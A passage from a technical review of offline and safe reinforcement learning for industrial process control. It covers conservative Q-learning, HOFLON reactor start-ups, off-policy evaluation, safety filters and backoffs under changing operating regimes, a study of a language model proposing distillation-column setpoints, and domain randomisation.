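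where $\mathcal D$ is the set of records. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in each state, so minimising the first term lowers high estimates and raises those of recorded actions. For example, let the critic's estimates for three actions be 12, 10 and 8, with only the second in the records. The extra term pushes the first down with a strength of $0.87\alpha$, pushes the second up with $0.88\alpha$ and hardly affects the third.

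The weight $\alpha$ sets how cautious the policy is. If it is too small, the policy again chooses actions whose value is overestimated, and if it is too large, the policy merely copies the operators. The method also favors actions that are common in the records, even if they were unsafe. If operators often ran the reactor above its temperature limit, only a penalty in the reward will discourage the policy from doing the same.

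Park and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on several simulated reactors and found that it controlled them better than MPC with a model fitted to the same data. This favours learning a controller directly from plant records over using the records to fit a model for MPC. It does not show that conservative Q-learning would outperform MPC as normally installed, because companies usually run dedicated plant tests before installing MPC.

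Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem by never evaluating an action outside the records. It replaces the maximum with a value $V(s)$, fitted to the recorded actions in a way that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a state led to a value of 0 and half to 10, an ordinary least-squares fit gives 5. Weighting underestimates nine times as heavily gives 9, close to the best recorded value. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than $V(s)$.

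### Correcting actions with a convex cost model

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* applied implicit Q-learning to a simulated polymerisation reactor in three situations: a start-up, a change to a hotter grade with less polymer, and the change back. The reactor can run away at about 365 K, only 10 K above the hotter grade's setpoint. Each situation had its own training set of 100 runs under PI control. For comparison, the study trained policies by behaviour cloning, which imitates all the recorded actions equally and ignores the reward.

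During operation, a second network adjusts each action the policy proposes. It predicts a cost $\hat c(s,a)$, the sum of the errors in concentration and temperature, and the controller moves the action a small step downhill:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a\, \hat c(s,a)$$

An ordinary network's cost surface may have many dips, so moving downhill can lead to a point that isn't the lowest. The study therefore used an input-convex network, whose weights on the action path cannot be negative. For any given state, its cost surface has no separate local dips where a correction could get stuck.

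The convex network's corrections worked better than an ordinary network's, even though its cost predictions were less accurate (an average error of 2.20 versus 0.47). The two networks often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. One likely reason is that the inputs include the current errors, so a network can predict the cost well while almost ignoring the action. In that case, accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to how well the corrections will work.

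The scores below are averages on a scale where the worst recorded PI run is 0 and the best is 100.

| Controller | Start-up | To the hotter grade | Back to the cooler grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

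Correction greatly improved the cloned policy, which had learned to copy slow controllers in the data. It made little difference to the better policy, although the worst start-up result improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

Despite the study's title, the cost measures distance from the setpoints, not limit violations. The correction would therefore move the reactor towards a setpoint even if the quickest route crossed a temperature limit. Preventing this would still require a safety filter with an explicit limit and a model.

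### The HOFLON start-ups

HOFLON (Hybrid Offline Learning and Online Optimisation) searches every half hour for the action with the best predicted return, instead of using a policy network. "Online" refers to this search, since no learning takes place on the plant.

Its critic avoids the repeated maximum. Durkin and colleagues calculated the discounted reward that followed each record and fitted the critic to these totals. The critic therefore predicts the return from taking one new action and then continuing as the recorded controllers did. Repeating the search at every step can still combine the best parts of different runs. But the search covers the whole permitted range, so it can still pick an action that the critic overrates.

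The original design discourages this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded combinations of state and action and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations poorly, and the controller subtracts the reconstruction error from the predicted return. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, replaced both the critic and the autoencoder with one Gaussian process. It predicts a mean return $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that grows where records are scarce. The controller chooses

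$$a_k = \arg\max_a\; \mu(s_k,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s_k,a) - \lambda\,\|a-a_{k-1}\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the penalty for uncertainty and the last term discourages abrupt moves. On recorded start-ups that the model had not seen, $\sigma$ was typically 4.3. Far from any data it approaches 481. With $\kappa = 3$, a familiar action therefore loses about 13 units of predicted return and a completely unfamiliar one about 1,440.

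The controller had to bring the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ while holding the reactor at 350 K. Chan and colleagues trained five critics of each kind and ran each with three sequences of measurement noise, for 15 runs per controller. They counted a run as failed if its total reward was below 6,000.

| Controller | Failed runs | Median reward | Lowest reward | Highest temperature |
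|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI start-ups | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 5,752 | 360.3 K |
| Original critic, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 374.7 K |
| Original critic, autoencoder penalty | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 363.6 K |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa=0$ | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 567.7 K |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa=3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 355.7 K |

The failures at $\kappa = 0$ are a clear example of extrapolation error. After about ten hours, the controller set the coolant to 400 K, the top of its range. The training data contained no records near that temperature, so the Gaussian process predicted the average return of the data. This was higher than its predictions for familiar actions, so the search chose 400 K and the reactor ran away. At $\kappa = 3$, the median reward exceeded the 12,327 scored by the best recorded start-up.

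Across the possible actions in one typical state, the original penalty varied by only 0.024 units, while the predicted return varied by 247. The penalty could still affect the choice of action because the original critic is a set of decision trees, which predict the same return across whole ranges of actions. Within such a range, the penalty determines which action is chosen. Removing the penalty led to four failures, three of them with the same critic. Making it 10,000 times larger also prevented every failure and kept the reactor below 357 K, so the published weight was probably far too small.

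The Gaussian process also has a sensitive setting, the kernel, which determines how quickly predictions may change between records. The results in the table use a Matérn kernel, and none of the 60 runs with $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 3 failed. With a smoother, squared-exponential kernel, 12 of 15 runs failed at $\kappa = 0.25$. None failed at $\kappa = 3$, but the reactor settled 2 K too hot. Both versions explained about 98% of the variation in return across recorded start-ups not used in training. Their training also differed in other ways, so the kernel may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

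### What the HOFLON test leaves out

Every run began from the same state, and the plant's parameters never changed. Only the measurement noise varied, so the test included no fouling, feed changes or other disturbances. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation. The uncertainty penalty would not necessarily detect such a change, because $\sigma$ measures how unfamiliar the measurements and actions are. If fouling reduced heat transfer by a fifth, the reactor and coolant temperatures might still fall within the recorded range. The penalty would then stay small even though the predicted return was wrong.

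The critics also received noise-free values for the concentrations of initiator and radicals, the short-lived molecules that carry the reaction. Few plants could measure these concentrations, and the policies in the action-correction study had to work without them.

Fifteen runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, 15 successes would show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Chan and colleagues also chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same noise sequences as in the final test, although with the other kernel.

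The theory offers limited reassurance. For one fixed action and a well-calibrated model, the true expected return exceeds $\mu - 3\sigma$ with a probability of 99.87%. But the search compares several hundred actions and picks the one that looks best, so this probability does not apply to the chosen action. A separate bound limits how much worse the controller can perform than the recorded practice, if the model's errors stay within $\kappa\sigma$. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\sigma = 4.3$, the bound permits a loss of about 260 in discounted return, compared with a total return of about 500 for a reactor held exactly at both setpoints. Chan and colleagues present the bound as a heuristic justification, not a guarantee.

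The reward contains no temperature limit either. The reactor stayed cool at $\kappa = 3$ because it had stayed fairly cool in the records, and the controller kept close to the recorded operation. If the records had included profitable operation near a runaway, the penalty would not have discouraged it.

### Judging a policy from old data

Chan and colleagues could choose $\kappa$ by running the simulator. A plant that turns to offline learning because it has no simulator would have to choose it some other way. Off-policy evaluation is meant to help with such choices by estimating a new policy's performance from records of the old one. The basic method, importance sampling, averages the recorded returns $G_m$ over $M$ runs, giving more weight to runs that the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to produce than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

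$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^m\mid s_t^m)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^m\mid s_t^m)}$$

Suppose an operator chose between two valve settings at each step by tossing a coin, and the new policy always chooses the first. The probability that the operator made the same choices as the new policy throughout a ten-step run is 1/1,024. The estimate of the new policy's performance gives matching runs a weight of 1,024 and all others a weight of zero. It is correct on average, but a thousand recorded runs contain only about one useful example. For a 200-step start-up, getting one useful example would take around $10^{60}$ runs.

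As Bloor and colleagues explain in their survey, most industrial controllers are deterministic, so in a given state the records contain only one action. If the new policy would have chosen a different action, importance sampling gives the whole run a weight of zero. The PI loops in the HOFLON data calculate exact coolant temperatures, and a new controller would practically never choose the same ones. Importance sampling would therefore give an estimate of zero for both the successful controller with $\kappa = 3$ and the one that made the reactor run away.

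A change in the plant causes a different error. The probability of a recorded run depends on the plant as well as on the policy, so the correct weight is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state. If the plant has not changed, the second fraction equals 1 and drops out. After a heat exchanger has fouled or a catalyst has aged, it does not, and calculating it requires a model of the plant in its new condition. Bloor and colleagues note that more refined estimators, such as weighted importance sampling, reduce the scatter of the estimates but solve neither problem.

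Checking the critic against unseen records is no substitute for a simulator, as the two kernels showed. An engineer without a simulator could start with a large $\kappa$, which keeps the controller close to recorded operation, and reduce it gradually under supervision, but each reduction would be an experiment on the plant.

### Policies trained on real plant records

Park, Choi and colleagues applied offline learning to an industrial dividing-wall column, a distillation column with a vertical partition that lets one vessel separate three or more products. They trained a temperature controller on historical data and then fine-tuned it on the operating column, according to Bloor and colleagues' survey. Operators had adjusted the column by hand in distinct steps, so the controller chooses from a list of moves. It uses a network with memory to process a sequence of past measurements. Bloor and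 colleagues describe the offline training as successful but give no figures for control performance or limit violations.

Cal-QL adapts conservative Q-learning for this second stage, fine-tuning. Ordinary conservative Q-learning can push value estimates far below the returns the plant achieves. Once fine-tuning begins, a mediocre new action then looks better than the good recorded ones, and the policy loses what it has learned. Cal-QL stops lowering the estimates when they reach the value of a reference policy, such as the recorded one. Because fine-tuning takes place on the live plant, the finished controller has not learned from records alone.

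*Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System* (2025) reports a measured result from a paste thickener at a copper mine. In this tank, solids settle out of a slurry and leave at the bottom as a dense paste. A policy trained offline on records from a suboptimal controller reduced the error in the paste's concentration by more than 12%.

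## How learned policies behave when the operating regime changes

Each method of keeping a learned policy within limits relies on something about the plant staying the same, such as the size of its disturbances, the accuracy of a model or the direction in which a valve moves a temperature. A new operating regime can change any of these while every sensor reading still looks normal. The policy and most of the checks around it then continue to operate as they did before the change.

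### Budgets and backoffs

A Lagrangian multiplier penalizes constraint violations only during training. The finished policy doesn't contain the multiplier, so nothing raises the penalty if the plant later exceeds its budget for violations.

The reactor is allowed an average of 0.5 kelvin-hours a day above 350 K. When the temperature has a standard deviation of 1.2 K, a policy meets this budget by holding the average at about 347.9 K. If the plant switches to a supplier whose feed is more variable, and the standard deviation doubles to 2.4 K, the reactor uses about 6 kelvin-hours a day at the same average temperature, 12 times the budget.

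Backoffs fail in the same way. The table shows the share of time steps above 350 K for two backoffs, calculated for normally distributed temperatures. The 2.8 K backoff allows a 1% chance of exceeding 350 K at each step, and the 4.5 K backoff covers a whole 60-step run.

| Change in operation | 2.8 K backoff | 4.5 K backoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard deviation 1.2 K) | 1% | 0.008% |
| Average 1 K warmer | 7% | 0.2% |
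| Standard deviation 2.4 K | 12% | 3% |
| Both | 23% | 7% |

When the standard deviation doubles, the larger backoff still gives fewer violations than the smaller one, but it misses its guarantee by more. Its violation rate rises more than 300-fold, compared with 12-fold for the smaller backoff. The design allowed a violation in at most one run in 100, but runs now average about two violations each.

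Restoring the 1% rate would take a 5.6 K backoff, which some plants don't have room for. The PC-Gym reactor, for example, has a band of 321–327 K, so even if its average temperature were exactly in the middle, it would be outside its limits 21% of the time.

Training on a wider range of simulated conditions helps only if that range includes the new regime. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), which also uses backoffs, assumes that a model and a description of its uncertainty are available before training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), fixed constraints reduced violations compared with unconstrained learning but remained vulnerable to strong changes in conditions.

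### Filters with an outdated model

Bo and colleagues proved that their supervisor keeps a reactor inside its control invariant set, provided disturbances stay within a known bound. Fouling can violate this condition even when no disturbance is unusual.

Suppose deposits reduce heat transfer by 20%. With the reactor at 355 K and the coolant at its coldest, cooling and cold feed lower the temperature by 122 K per minute instead of 151. The highest concentration from which the reactor can avoid overheating falls from 0.51 to 0.41 mol/L. An unchanged filter would still accept concentrations between these two values, even though the reactor would overheat at any available coolant temperature.

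The supervisor's outdated model also mispredicts the reactor's temperature. At 350 K with the coldest coolant, the reactor would end a six-second control interval about 3 K hotter than predicted, which exceeds the 2 K disturbance that the robust set allows for. When the supervisor rejects an action, it retrains the policy on predictions from the same model, so retraining would not correct the error.

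A predictive filter's guarantee also depends on its final set being invariant, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). If a new feed moves the steady state that engineers built this set around, or changes the gain of the backup loop there, the filter may approve plans that end in a region that is no longer safe.

A safety filter can still help when its models no longer match the system. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested this on a simulated vehicle by reducing the friction without updating the filter's models. At 70% of the original friction, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts, and the planner with the filter was unsafe on 1 of 16.

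However, the share of steps in which the filter needed its slack variable rose from 0.16% to between 1.0% and 1.4%. Engineers at a process plant could treat a similar rise as a warning that the model no longer fits.

Learned safety filters also depend on the accuracy of their predictions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) compares two rules for switching from the normal policy to a safe one. A fixed threshold led to more violations than one adjusted in response to recent prediction errors, especially outside the training conditions. The tests used a simulated car and a standard set of safety tasks.

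### Familiar measurements, different results

Offline learning has trouble with state–action combinations that never appear in the records, which Durkin and colleagues call distributional shift. A change of regime adds a different problem, because a recorded combination may now have a different result.

In an earlier example, a temperature error $e$ became $e' = 0.9e + 0.2u$ after a change $u$ in coolant temperature, and the recorded controllers used $u=-e$ and $u=-2e$. A critic that learned this relationship correctly would rate $u=-4.5e$ highest, since it removes the error in one step. A more cautious policy might stay at $u=-2e$. The table shows the error remaining after one step if the coolant's effect changes.

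| Effect of the coolant | Policy with $u=-4.5e$ | Policy with $u=-2e$ |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded (0.2) | 0 | $0.5e$ |
| Twice as strong (0.4) | $-0.9e$ | $0.1e$ |
| Two and a half times as strong (0.5) | $-1.35e$ | $-0.1e$ |
| Reversed (−0.2) | $1.8e$ | $1.3e$ |

The error grows whenever the multiplier's magnitude exceeds 1. The aggressive policy becomes unstable once the coolant's effect slightly more than doubles, while the cautious one remains stable under an almost fivefold increase. Staying close to recorded operation can therefore protect against a stronger gain, at least where the recorded controllers were gentle, but it gives almost no protection if the gain changes sign.

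### Gains that change direction or sign

In a coupled plant, a change of operating regime can also change which variables a combination of moves affects, as it does between the two operating points of Skogestad and Morari's distillation column.

At the first operating point, cutting reflux by 0.0315 kmol/min and boilup by 0.0320 kmol/min raises the light fraction of the bottom product by 0.1 percentage points and leaves the top product unchanged. At the second point, the same moves raise the light fraction by 0.075 percentage points in the top product but only 0.01 in the bottom. A policy that had learned to use this combination to adjust the bottom product would mostly change the top product instead. That change may be acceptable, depending on the specifications, because the top product at the second point contains much more impurity.

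A change of sign is more dangerous. It can happen in the quadruple tank when two valves move, and in the reactor that Bloor and colleagues used to test learned PID tuning. In that reactor, the concentration of product B peaks at about 390 K, and beyond that point hotter coolant lowers the concentration instead of raising it.

The policy that became unstable near this peak could set the loop's gain anywhere between −5 and 25, so the controller's structure allowed the right response. However, its original training setpoints did not require a gain near zero or below.

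A filter can cause the violation it is meant to prevent if the gain in its model has the wrong sign. Suppose a filter must keep the concentration of B above a minimum, and its model is based on operation below 390 K. When it predicts a shortage, it raises the coolant temperature, which destroys more B beyond the peak. If the true gain has the same size as the modelled gain but the opposite sign, each correction doubles the predicted shortage instead of removing it, and the filter makes a larger correction at the next step.

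### A language model supervising a distillation column

In a July 2026 study, Rosenthal compared controllers on Column A over a range of feed conditions. The supervisor was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read a text summary of the measurements every five minutes and proposed purity setpoints for the two products. Because the supervisor was not a policy trained on the plant, the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but it tests conventional control and a simulation-based safety check under the same changes of regime.

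The study compares four configurations:

- PID loops with fixed purity setpoints
- linear MPC with fixed purity setpoints
- linear MPC with setpoints from the language model
- the same arrangement with a simulation check on every proposed setpoint

The off-nominal tests used 16 operating points, combining feed flows of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 kmol/min with feeds containing 45%, 47.5%, 52.5% and 55% light component. In the target test, the column started with the reflux and boilup of its normal operating point and had to reach 99% light component at the top and 1% at the bottom. In the disturbance test, it started on specification and had to stay on specification when the feed changed. Rosenthal repeated each case ten times with the language model because its answers vary.

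The score was the composition error accumulated over time, taken at the 95th percentile so that it reflects the worse runs.

| Test | Linear MPC | MPC with language-model setpoints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target off-nominal | 162 | 58.6 | 0.36 |
| Rejecting disturbances off-nominal | 0.38 | 3.90 | about 10 |

The supervisor had an advantage in the target test because the column started far from the conditions where a linear model is accurate, and changing the setpoints along the way helped. But its score of 58.6 was still poor. Even if that is the total for five one-hour scenarios, it corresponds to an average combined error of about 20 percentage points in the two compositions. About 416 of the language model's 800 target runs also collapsed before finishing, so the ratio probably reflects the easier cases.

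In the disturbance test, the best strategy was usually to leave the setpoints unchanged. The language-model supervisor failed most seriously when feed flow rose by 20% at an operating point that already had high throughput and a rich feed. In 6 of 10 runs, it treated the drifting bottom composition as a new target and moved the setpoint to follow it. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt reduced this to 0 of 10, so the failure came from an ambiguous instruction, not from the column's dynamics.

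The size of the disadvantage also depends on the language model. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, did only 1.7 to 2 times worse than MPC in the disturbance test. It finished 33 of its 800 target runs, too few to confirm the first model's advantage in those runs.

### What the simulation check caught

Before accepting a proposal, the check copies the state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints. It then tests nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If any limit is violated, it substitutes the last accepted setpoints. Rosenthal tested this configuration at only four operating points, including the normal one, and not on the full grid.

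The check limited the worst failures. At the operating point where the supervisor followed the drifting composition, the check reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77. At another, where the supervisor made the same mistake with the top product, the error fell from 9.5 to 0.60. However, none of the runs examined for recovery returned to specification within the hour. The check had accepted the first few bad setpoints because each was harmless over 30 minutes, so by the time it intervened, the last accepted setpoint was already wrong.

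Most of the interventions, 534 of 590, occurred instead because the top product's specification of 99% was also its upper limit. After some feed changes, the MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above 99%, and the check counted this as a violation. In 221 of the 590 interventions, the check blocked the correct setpoint and replaced it with an identical one. In another 318, it replaced a setpoint that was off specification. The remaining 51 ended the run because there was no earlier setpoint to use.

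Fifty of those 51 were at a single operating point with low feed flow. The supervisor had behaved well there without the check, but with the check every run stopped at the first decision. A margin between the specification and the limit would have avoided most of these interventions. The margin has to cover the small overshoots of the control layer below, which differ between operating regimes.

These results are also a best case for the check's predictions, because the check simulated the column with the column's own equations. A real plant's simulator would have errors, probably larger ones in a regime that engineers had not used to build it.

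### Violations outside the training range

Many tests outside the training range, including the PC-Gym feed-temperature test and those of the learned PID tuning, report only tracking performance. They do not show how often the controller would have broken a limit.

A policy that performs well may still violate its constraints often, so violations have to be counted separately. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared robust learning algorithms on simulated robots under changed conditions. In a drawer-opening task, two policies both scored about 99.6% on performance, but one stayed within its budget for joint-limit violations in 84% of runs and the other in none.

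Their benchmark also combined several changes, as often happens in a plant. On two tasks, the combined changes were worse than any one alone, and the best algorithms lost more than half their normal score. Across the wider benchmark, the average advantage of robust algorithms over standard ones shrank from 10.3 to 5.1 points as the changes became larger.

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, counted constraint violations in a simulated pressurised-water nuclear reactor that adjusts its output to electricity demand. The controller adds boron or water to the coolant. It must keep the difference in power between the upper and lower halves of the core, as a share of total power, within five percentage points of a reference value. The policy is a neural network trained to imitate nonlinear MPC rather than by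 reinforcement learning.

Four versions of the network were each trained with 20 random seeds. On new 48-hour runs similar to those in training, the versions completed 94% to 97% of runs without violating the limit. When the planned demand reversed direction at short notice, the same networks completed between 10% and 26% of runs without a violation.

A simulation check restored most of the lost safety. At each step, it simulated 30 minutes of the network's planned actions and called the nonlinear MPC if they would break the limit. This raised the share of successful runs to about 98.5%, and the controller still ran almost five times as fast as MPC alone. MPC alone scored 100% because the test included only runs in which it could meet the limit.

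This test changed the demand but not the reactor's equations, and the check's model remained exact. The results therefore show that a check with an accurate model can rescue a policy in unfamiliar situations, but not what happens when the plant itself changes and the model is wrong.

The table sets this study beside others that count violations under changed or uncertain conditions.

| Plant (all simulated) | Shift | Method | Result |
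|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor, Beja-Battais and colleagues | Demand reverses at short notice | Network imitating MPC | Runs without a violation fell from 94–97% to 10–26% |
| Same | Same | Same, with simulation check and MPC as fallback | About 98.5% of runs without a violation |
| Lutein bioreactor, Mowbray and colleagues | From a fitted model to the original equations, with about 5% parameter uncertainty | Reinforcement learning with backoffs | All 500 runs within limits |
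| Stirred-tank reactor, Bo and colleagues | Random disturbances within the assumed bound | Reinforcement learning with a supervisor | No exits from the safe set in 10,000 runs, or 28 if the check ignored disturbances |
| Offshore gas compression, Torraca Neto and colleagues | Sudden rise in gas production | Reinforcement learning choosing setpoints | 80–90% more temperature violations than MPC |

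The two studies with the best results for reinforcement learning tested policies only within the range of uncertainty that the designers had planned for. The nuclear and gas studies tested policies outside that range, and those policies broke limits much more often unless a separate check intervened. None of the four studies tested the effects of fouling, catalyst ageing or lost equipment, so the changes that maintenance engineers deal with most often remain largely untested.

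### Standard algorithms on unfamiliar patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran a more controlled test of changed dynamics. They trained eight standard safe-learning algorithms to manage blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients. A patient is not a process plant, but the control problem is similar in that insulin acts with a delay, glucose must stay between two limits, and no sensor measures important properties such as insulin sensitivity.

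Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient from its age group and type of diabetes, much as a plant policy might be trained in a single operating regime. They then tested it on new patients without retraining it. The scores are the percentage of time that glucose stayed within 70–180 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 |
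| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the 80% target on the training patient but missed it on the others, where they spent 1.5 to 2.1 times as long outside the range. The eighth, PCPO, had already missed the target on the training patient. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian handle constraints in quite different ways, yet their performance fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less here than the variety of conditions in training.

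The test runs also lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, which may account for part of the decline. Training on several patients might have reduced the decline, but the study excluded this by design.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and discourages actions that would take it too low or too high. Its lower threshold is 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. The predictive model adjusts to each patient's recent data. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield improved PPO-Lagrangian by 14 percentage points and CPO by nearly as much.

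Other results were weaker. For patients without a pump, the shield increased PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 points but made glucose levels more variable. It could not improve PCPO much, because it only adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already proposes. The shield's formal guarantee holds only if its predictions stay within a stated error with a stated probability, and a large enough change in the patient could break that condition.

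A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with strong insulin corrections, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. A plant with fixed override rules could oscillate in the same way if its response became stronger or slower than the rules allow for.

### Fixed PID and MPC under the same changes

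Conventional controllers degrade too. In the learned-tuning study, the fixed PID controller also became unstable near the peak concentration of B. On the lutein bioreactor, nonlinear MPC without safety margins broke limits far more often than Mowbray and colleagues' policy, which had them.

Rosenthal also measured how the column's PID and MPC controllers handled feed changes starting from the normal operating point. The figures are accumulated composition errors, and those for the language model are medians over ten runs.

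| Feed change | PID | Linear MPC | MPC with language-model setpoints | Same, with simulation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | Similar; no interventions |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| 10% more light component | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10% less light component | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The PID loops handled a new feed composition fairly well, but a 20% change in flow increased their error about 17-fold. MPC was much less sensitive, but it had more trouble when it started away from normal operation, even though it had a separate linear model for each operating point. The off-nominal comparison used a version of MPC with penalties on valve movement 100 times larger than the original's. This version still failed in the corner of the grid with low flow and little light component, where the gain matrix was nearly singular.

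Removing MPC did not improve the language model's results. When the language model set the PID loops' targets directly, errors were 1.8 to 8 times as large as with fixed setpoints.

Engineers can predict more of a conventional controller's behaviour in a new regime than a learned policy's, and this is the main difference between the two. Integral action removes a lasting offset without a model if the loop stays stable and the valve still has range to move. MPC usually corrects its next prediction by the difference between its last prediction and the new measurement. This helps with a constant error, such as a steady loss of cooling, but not with a gain that has changed size or sign.

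Engineers can also calculate how much change a simple controller tolerates. In the temperature example, one line of algebra is enough to find that $u=-2e$ remains stable until the coolant's effect is 4.75 times its original size. For a neural network that controls several valves, the practical way to find the equivalent limit is to simulate the changed plant. That requires a model of the new regime, which may not exist until the plant has run in it for some time.

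## Adapting a policy to a new regime

Engineers can prepare a policy for a new regime in advance, let it adjust once the plant has changed, or switch to another controller. The table compares six methods.

| Remedy | Changes it covers | Data needed from the changed plant | Limits during adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on randomised plants | Those inside the simulated range | None | Nothing adapts, so limits hold only as well as they did in training |
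| Weighted bank of models | Plants that resemble a mixture of the models | A few steps of prediction errors | At risk until the weights settle |
| Meta-learning | Plants like those in training | Recent measurements, with enough movement | Not enforced |
| Fine-tuning | Any in principle, but mostly small ones in tests | Many steps, each with a reward | At risk from exploration unless a filter intervenes |
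| Transfer from a similar plant | Plants close to the original | Less than training from scratch | Hold if the safe set is right for the new plant |
| Detection and handover | Any that show up in the measurements | Enough to tell a change from noise | Depend on the conventional controller |

### Training on many simulated plants

Domain randomisation draws new plant parameters for each training run, so that one policy has to work on all of them. In *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control*, Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025) applied it to a simulated 25-hour batch in which *E. coli* bacteria make fatty acids. Every hour, the policy adjusts how much of a key enzyme the cells produce. More enzyme speeds up production, but too much is toxic. They varied the starting conditions and two kinetic parameters, and trained and tested a separate policy at each level of uncertainty.

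As the uncertainty rose from zero to 25%, the policies' average final concentration fell 15%, from 2.27 to 1.93 g/L. With a constant input, the same at every level, it fell 14%, from 1.61 to 1.38 g/L, so most of the decline probably came from the harder conditions rather than from making the policies robust. Training included no limit on the enzyme. The policies kept its average level below the toxic threshold, apart from a brief overshoot at 20% and 25% uncertainty, but the average does not show how many individual batches exceeded the threshold.

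The earlier temperature example isolates the price of robustness. The error $e$ becomes $e' = 0.9e + bu$ one step later, and the coolant's effect $b$ is normally 0.2. If the policy is $u=-ke$ and $b$ varies between training runs, the gain that minimises the average squared error after one step is

$$k = \frac{0.9\;\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}$$

| Range of $b$ in training (uniform) | Best $k$ | Error left after one step on the usual plant |
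|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | 1.7 | 56% |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 90% |

Designing a fixed policy to handle a wider range of plant conditions makes it respond more slowly on the usual plant. If the range is so wide that adding coolant could either raise or lower the controlled variable, the best fixed policy is to do nothing, because it can't tell which way to adjust the coolant.

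*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that narrow randomisation bounds hurt generalisation and wide ones reduce performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first narrowing the uncertainty by system identification (fitting a model to measurements), then randomising only what remains, with plausible dependencies between parameters.

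Those dependencies matter especially in a coupled plant. If a simulator varied the distillation column's four gains independently by up to 5%, the determinant of the gain matrix would have the wrong sign in about 30% of the simulated columns. In those columns, the moves that normally make both products purer would make both less pure. A policy trained on this mixture would learn to do very little in the weak direction, even though the real column may never show this reversal.

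Theory gives some support for randomisation. For linear plants, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a suitable randomisation range and plenty of data, performance improves as fast as when the designer treats the best-fitting model as exact. The bound for robust control, which is designed for the worst case, is weaker, probably because it is more conservative. However, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the gap between simulated and real performance assume a finite set of actions, whereas valve openings vary continuously.

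### A bank of models

Instead of finding one compromise, a controller can work out which of several models currently fits the plant. Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control*, a study from ABB, update the probability of each model $i$ at every step $k$ from its prediction error $e_i$:

$$p_{i,k} = \frac{\exp(-e_{i,k}^{\mathsf T}\Lambda\, e_{i,k})\;p_{i,k-1}}{\sum_j \exp(-e_{j,k}^{\mathsf T}\Lambda\, e_{j,k})\;p_{j,k-1}}$$

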